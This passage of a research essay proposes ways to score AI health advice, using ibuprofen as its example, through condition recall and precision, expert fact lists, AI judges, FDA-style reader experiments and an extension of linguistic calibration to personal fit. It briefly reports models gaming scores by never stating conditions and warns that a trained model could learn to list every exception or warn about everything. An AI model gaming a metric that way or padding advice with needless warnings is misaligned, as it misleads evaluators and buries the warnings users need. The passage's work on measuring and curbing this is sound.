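precision = conditions and questions in the reply that concern a fact on the list / all its conditions and questions

Suppose the list for the ibuprofen question has four facts: kidney disease, blood thinners, a past stomach ulcer and pregnancy. Every reply in the table starts by recommending one or two tablets with food.

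| What the reply adds | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | Undefined |
| "Consult a professional before taking any medicine" | 0% | Undefined |
| "Ask a doctor first if you have kidney disease or take blood thinners" | 50% | 100% |
| Sixteen exceptions, including all four on the list | 100% | 25% |

The confident reply and the one with a generic disclaimer get the same score because neither names a fact on the list. The reply with sixteen exceptions has perfect recall, but a reader has to get through twelve unnecessary ones to find the four that matter. F1, which combines recall and precision, is 0.67 for the reply with two conditions and 0.40 for the one with sixteen.

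This result depends on keeping the experts' list short. Nearly every warning on an ibuprofen packet would change the advice for somebody, so if the experts listed all sixteen exceptions, the longest reply would get a perfect score. They need a rule for leaving facts out. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents given incomplete instructions, ranks missing details by multiplying how badly each one's absence would harm the task by how hard it is to guess. For advice, the experts could consider how many askers a fact applies to, how much harm the wrong advice would do them, and how likely they are to think of the fact themselves. An allergy to ibuprofen would probably stay off the list because people who have one are likely to think of it themselves.

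The facts on the list also differ in importance. Suppose that 15 of every 100 askers have one of the four: six have kidney disease, four take blood thinners, three have had an ulcer and two are pregnant. The reply with two conditions covers half the facts but 10 of the 15 people, so its recall weighted by people is 67%. Weighting by numbers alone would undervalue rare but serious dangers. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has a useful rule for such dangers, that relevant but non-essential questions can't make up for an essential omission. If the experts considered pregnancy essential, the reply with two conditions would fail, whatever its F1.

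### Deciding what earns credit

A reply should earn credit for stating a condition only if the instruction that follows is right. "If you have kidney disease, take it with plenty of water" names the right fact but gives dangerous advice. *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, scores the conditions a model identifies separately from its answers. Separate scores would show where such a reply went wrong.

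Broad questions are harder to score. "Do you have any health problems or take any medicines?" could cover the whole list, but someone whose kidney disease causes no symptoms might answer no. Researchers could ask the question to people to whom each fact applies and give credit based on how many mention it. They should also score the AI's next reply. If the user has said that a recent test showed healthy kidneys, another kidney warning should lower precision.

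As with the heat wrap items in the test of stated numbers, some questions should need no conditions, so that models that warn about everything lose points. But these questions make a combined score misleading. Sun and colleagues found that their models scored best on answers with conditions when they never stated any, presumably because an empty list earns full marks whenever no condition applies. Reporting recall and precision separately would make it clear when a model has learned to leave out conditions altogether.

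The experts should write their list without relying on details deleted from a question. *When and What to Ask* (2026) removes details from complete questions and uses them as a checklist of what a model should ask about. For one exam question about a sick child, the checklist includes the child's exact age, vital signs and geographic origin. This method is efficient, but a deleted detail can be irrelevant to the answer. The method also can't produce a list for "Should I take ibuprofen for my back?", because nobody deleted anything from that question.

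### Why AI judges need expert checks

An AI judge could compare thousands of replies with the experts' lists at little cost, but its instructions can determine the result. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates grading criteria automatically, instructs its model not to flag missing caveats about conditions "the user gave no signal of." Under that instruction, a judge would accept an ibuprofen reply that never mentioned kidneys. But the same instructions list contraindications among the things a reply may be missing, so another judge could reasonably reject the same reply. The restriction sensibly keeps judges from always finding one more caveat to require. A fixed list would also do this, without excusing the missing kidney warning.

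Human experts also disagree about this kind of grading. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbot replies met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall. Of the seven types of cases, those about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate, at 30%, and those about hedging had the lowest, at 19%.

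For a subset of cases, another group of physicians had recorded why each question was uncertain. The graders disagreed more often when the question lacked context or was ambiguous (28% of cases) than when there was no uncertainty (13%) or only medical uncertainty (13%). The effect is easy to overstate, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nearly all cases had just two graders.

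These figures are a reason to have experts read complete profiles and list the facts that would change the advice before they see any replies. The AI judge would then only need to look for those facts in each reply. Experts should recheck a sample that includes replies the judge passed, since missing an omission is more dangerous than wrongly flagging one.

### What drug regulators ask consumers

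Readers who remember the conditions may still not apply them to themselves. Drug regulators have long tested this with packaging. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) advises companies on testing whether people can use a label to decide if a drug is appropriate for them. Researchers show people the label and ask, "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" Separate studies test whether people understand the label.

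People can understand written advice and still misjudge whether it fits them. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reviews studies of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug that its maker wanted to sell without a prescription. About 90% of people understood warnings such as those about pregnancy and liver disease. Yet of 209 people who believed they could start taking the drug immediately, only three met every criterion on the label. The criteria included cholesterol levels and risk factors, which many people may not have known, and Catlin and Brass note that small departures from a label are often harmless. Even so, testing only whether people understood the label would have been very misleading.

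### An experiment with readers

The proposed experiment would apply this method to AI advice. Researchers would recruit adults whom the ibuprofen advice suits and adults whom it does not, such as people with kidney disease. Everyone would imagine having a sore back today but otherwise answer as themselves. Each person would read one reply, chosen at random from eight versions. Half the versions would use polished prose, and half would give the same information in clumsy sentences. Within each half, the reply would express one of four things:

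- no doubt
- doubt about the claim, such as "I'm only fairly sure that ibuprofen relieves back pain"
- a generic disclaimer
- the two stated conditions about kidney disease and blood thinners

Neutral filler would keep all versions the same length. Readers would then answer "Is this true?" and "Is this right for me?" on a scale from 0 to 100, and choose to take the tablets, avoid them, or ask a doctor or pharmacist first.

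The FDA's guidance recommends asking about medical history only after participants make their decision, since earlier questions could remind them of the fact they are supposed to notice. Researchers could therefore recruit through clinics, with permission to check records, and leave ibuprofen out of the invitation. The guidance also recommends including people with low literacy and offering "I don't know" as an answer to medical questions. The two ratings could also remind participants of the fact, so some participants should choose an action without giving ratings.

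The *fit discrimination gap* is the average rating for "Is this right for me?" among people the advice suits, minus the average among people it doesn't suit. A larger gap is better. Steyvers and colleagues use the similar term "discrimination gap" for how much worse readers are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones, so in their study a smaller gap is better.

The figures below are invented to show what a result might look like. The people in the "doesn't suit" column have kidney disease or take blood thinners.

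| Version | "Is this true?" | "Right for me?" (suits) | "Right for me?" (doesn't suit) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 84 | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| Doubt about the claim | 66 | 65 | 59 | 6 |
| Generic disclaimer | 82 | 75 | 68 | 7 |
| Two stated conditions | 84 | 81 | 42 | 39 |

In this example, doubt about the claim makes everyone more cautious, including people who would benefit from the drug. The conditions don't change belief in the claim, and they lower the fit rating mainly for people at risk. If readers matched the earlier expert verdicts of 95% and 10%, the gap would be 85 points.

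Fluent writing can do harm without changing the gap between the two groups' fit ratings. If polished prose raised every rating by eight points, the gap would stay the same, but kidney patients would be more confident in advice that is wrong for them. Researchers should therefore report both groups' ratings as well as the gap.

Researchers can randomly assign which version of the reply people read, but they can't randomly assign who has kidney disease. Kidney patients may be older or more wary of medicines, which could produce a gap of several points between their ratings and other people's whatever the reply contained. How much that gap changes between versions is stronger evidence, because the change comes from the text. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, 100 people per group and version would measure a change in the gap to within about 10 points. That would require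 1,600 people, half of them with a relevant condition. Having each person read several versions would save money, but people who had read the kidney warning once would remember it when rating later versions.

The experiment must also include people with a contraindication that the reply doesn't mention. Catlin and Brass warn that highlighting one warning may draw attention away from others, so someone taking sertraline might feel safer with this reply than with one that had no warnings.

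### From ratings to actions

What the reader does next matters more than a rating. The FDA's guidance groups people by whether the drug is appropriate for them and whether they choose to take it, then offers several ways to summarize the results. Suppose that after reading the reply that expresses no doubt, 90% of the people the advice suits choose the tablets, as do 80% of the people it doesn't suit. After the reply that includes the conditions, the figures are 85% and 35%.

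Among people at risk, the share who make the safe choice rises from 20% to 65%. But if 15% of all the people who ask are at risk, the share of people taking the tablets for whom the drug is suitable rises only from 86% to 93%. A company that published only the second comparison would make the conditions look much less useful than they are. For every 100 people who ask, about seven fewer would take tablets that don't suit them, while about four more would hesitate over tablets that would suit them.

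A choice on a questionnaire only predicts behavior. The FDA makes the same distinction, and leaves actual behavior to separate studies of how people use a drug. People seem to act on chatbot advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. For low-risk subjects such as exercise or household budgets, researchers could ask participants a week later what they had done.

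### Extending linguistic calibration to fit

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) judges a text by what its readers conclude from it. The paper defines a model as *linguistically calibrated* if the model's text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts. For example, suppose doctors read a model's notes on their patients and estimate each patient's chance of having a particular disease. If the notes are well calibrated, about 60% of the patients given a 60% chance have the disease.

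Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write such text. They first sampled many paragraphs on the same topic, had another model merge them into one with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama on the merged paragraphs. They then rewarded it for text that led a simulated reader to assign a high probability to the correct answer. Both simulated and human readers made much better calibrated forecasts from its text than from the text of a version trained only for accuracy, and their forecasts were about as accurate.

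Their questions came from trivia and science datasets, so the right answer was the same for every reader. They also told readers to ignore what they already knew. To test fit, researchers would ask readers whether the advice is right for them and tell them to use everything they know about themselves. The text would be calibrated for fit if, for example, the advice suited 80% of the readers who estimated an 80% chance that it suited them.

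Calibration alone would again be too weak a test, because readers who all estimated 82% for ibuprofen would be calibrated. Band and colleagues recognize the equivalent problem for factual claims, and check that their model's confidence matches its accuracy and also varies.

A paragraph that states conditions can lead readers to different estimates of whether the advice fits them. In the ibuprofen example, the Brier score is 0.146 if all readers estimate 82%, and 0.054 if they can identify any contraindication they have. With the two-condition reply, people with kidney disease or on blood thinners could estimate 10% and everyone else 90%, for a score of 0.088. Two short conditions would provide about 63% of the possible improvement if everyone read and applied them. People who have an ulcer or are pregnant would also estimate 90%, up from 82%, even though the advice doesn't fit them.

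A developer could use that score as a training reward, with simulated readers who each have a profile. But a language model playing a kidney patient has probably learned that ibuprofen can harm kidneys, so it could reject the tablets even if the reply contained no warning. Training would then reward the warning too little. The model being trained could also learn to list every exception, because long replies don't put off simulated readers. The reward would therefore need a penalty for length, and real readers would have to check the results.

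This extension is still needed despite later work on wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) presents a method that rewrites a finished reply so that its language matches a calibrated level of confidence. The method could change "ibuprofen will help" to "ibuprofen will probably help," but it couldn't add a warning about kidneys.

### The price of asking and of stating conditions

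A stated condition takes a few seconds to read, and the warning doesn't apply to most readers. Catlin and Brass cite several studies in which fewer than half of consumers read the whole label before taking a nonprescription medicine, so the people who need a warning may not read it if the reply is long.

Extra length doesn't always make a reply worse. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt that tells a model to ask focused questions and give guidance under explicit assumptions. All four models tested with it scored higher on a set of professional health questions, even after an adjustment for length. The prompt also tells models to check for mistakes in the request, so the questions and assumptions may not account for the whole gain. Litvak and Liu's list of unknown personal facts lowered the usefulness of first replies by about a third of a point out of five for Llama 3.3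 70B and DeepSeek V3, but hardly affected the other three models.

Questions demand more of the user than conditions do because the user has to reply. Pu and colleagues note that questions interrupt the user, cause delay, and reduce trust when an agent asks too much. When they removed one detail from a set of tasks, letting agents ask about it raised success by 11 to 32 percentage points. They also measured the improvement per question and found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and Gemini models too few. Researchers could similarly measure how much each added question or condition widens the fit discrimination gap. A developer could stop adding them when the gain became too small to justify the reader's time.

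Some important questions are less useful to ask because they are hard to answer. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), which concerns questions to clinicians about medical notes, scores the importance of the missing information separately from the effort of answering. A question about kidney function would score high on importance, but many users couldn't answer it. The model must treat "I don't know" differently from "no," perhaps by recommending a pharmacist or an option that is safe whatever the answer is. A test that included only users who know their diagnoses wouldn't show whether the model makes this distinction.

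Conditional advice lets users keep personal facts private, but advice that uses those facts can be easier to follow. *Personalized labeling* (Liu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of a phone app that would compare a drug's warnings with the user's medical history and show a green check mark or a red stop sign. Among people who had learned what the symbols meant, accuracy rose from 93% with ordinary labels to 98% with the symbols, and decision time fell from 19 seconds to 10. To get that benefit in a shop, people would have to install the app and give it their health records.

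Regulators have begun to accept that written information isn't enough for some decisions. The FDA's *Nonprescription drug product with an additional condition for nonprescription use* (2024) allows companies to sell certain drugs without a prescription if they add a step that ensures people choose or use them appropriately. A chatbot might similarly require users to answer a question about pregnancy before it recommends a particular drug. That would protect people who skip warnings, but it would exclude anyone who couldn't answer or preferred not to.

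### Testing with people at risk

The reader experiment would show people with kidney disease a recommendation that could harm them, and some would see no warning. Participants take no drug in the study, but they might remember the advice the next time their back hurts. Researchers should correct the advice in writing before anyone leaves and check that each person understood the correction. They also need an ethics board's approval and a clinician available to answer questions.

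Researchers can't tell kidney patients beforehand that the advice is unsafe for them without giving away the answer. They could tell all participants that some replies may be unsuitable and that nobody should act on them until the study ends. This warning would make participants more cautious than ordinary users, but equally cautious about every version of the advice, so researchers could still compare the versions.

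Using fictional patients, as Kempermann and colleagues did, would avoid most of the risk, but it would probably make readers look better at judging fit than they are. Participants in the label experiment also judged drugs for people described on a screen, and they were right 93% of the time even with ordinary labels. The description gave them the relevant fact, whereas a real kidney patient has to think of it herself.

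For subjects such as self-harm or recovery from anorexia, that bias is worth accepting, because a later correction might not undo the harm. For advice about ibuprofen, researchers could start with fictional patients, discard any version of the advice that performed badly, and show the rest to a small group of real patients.
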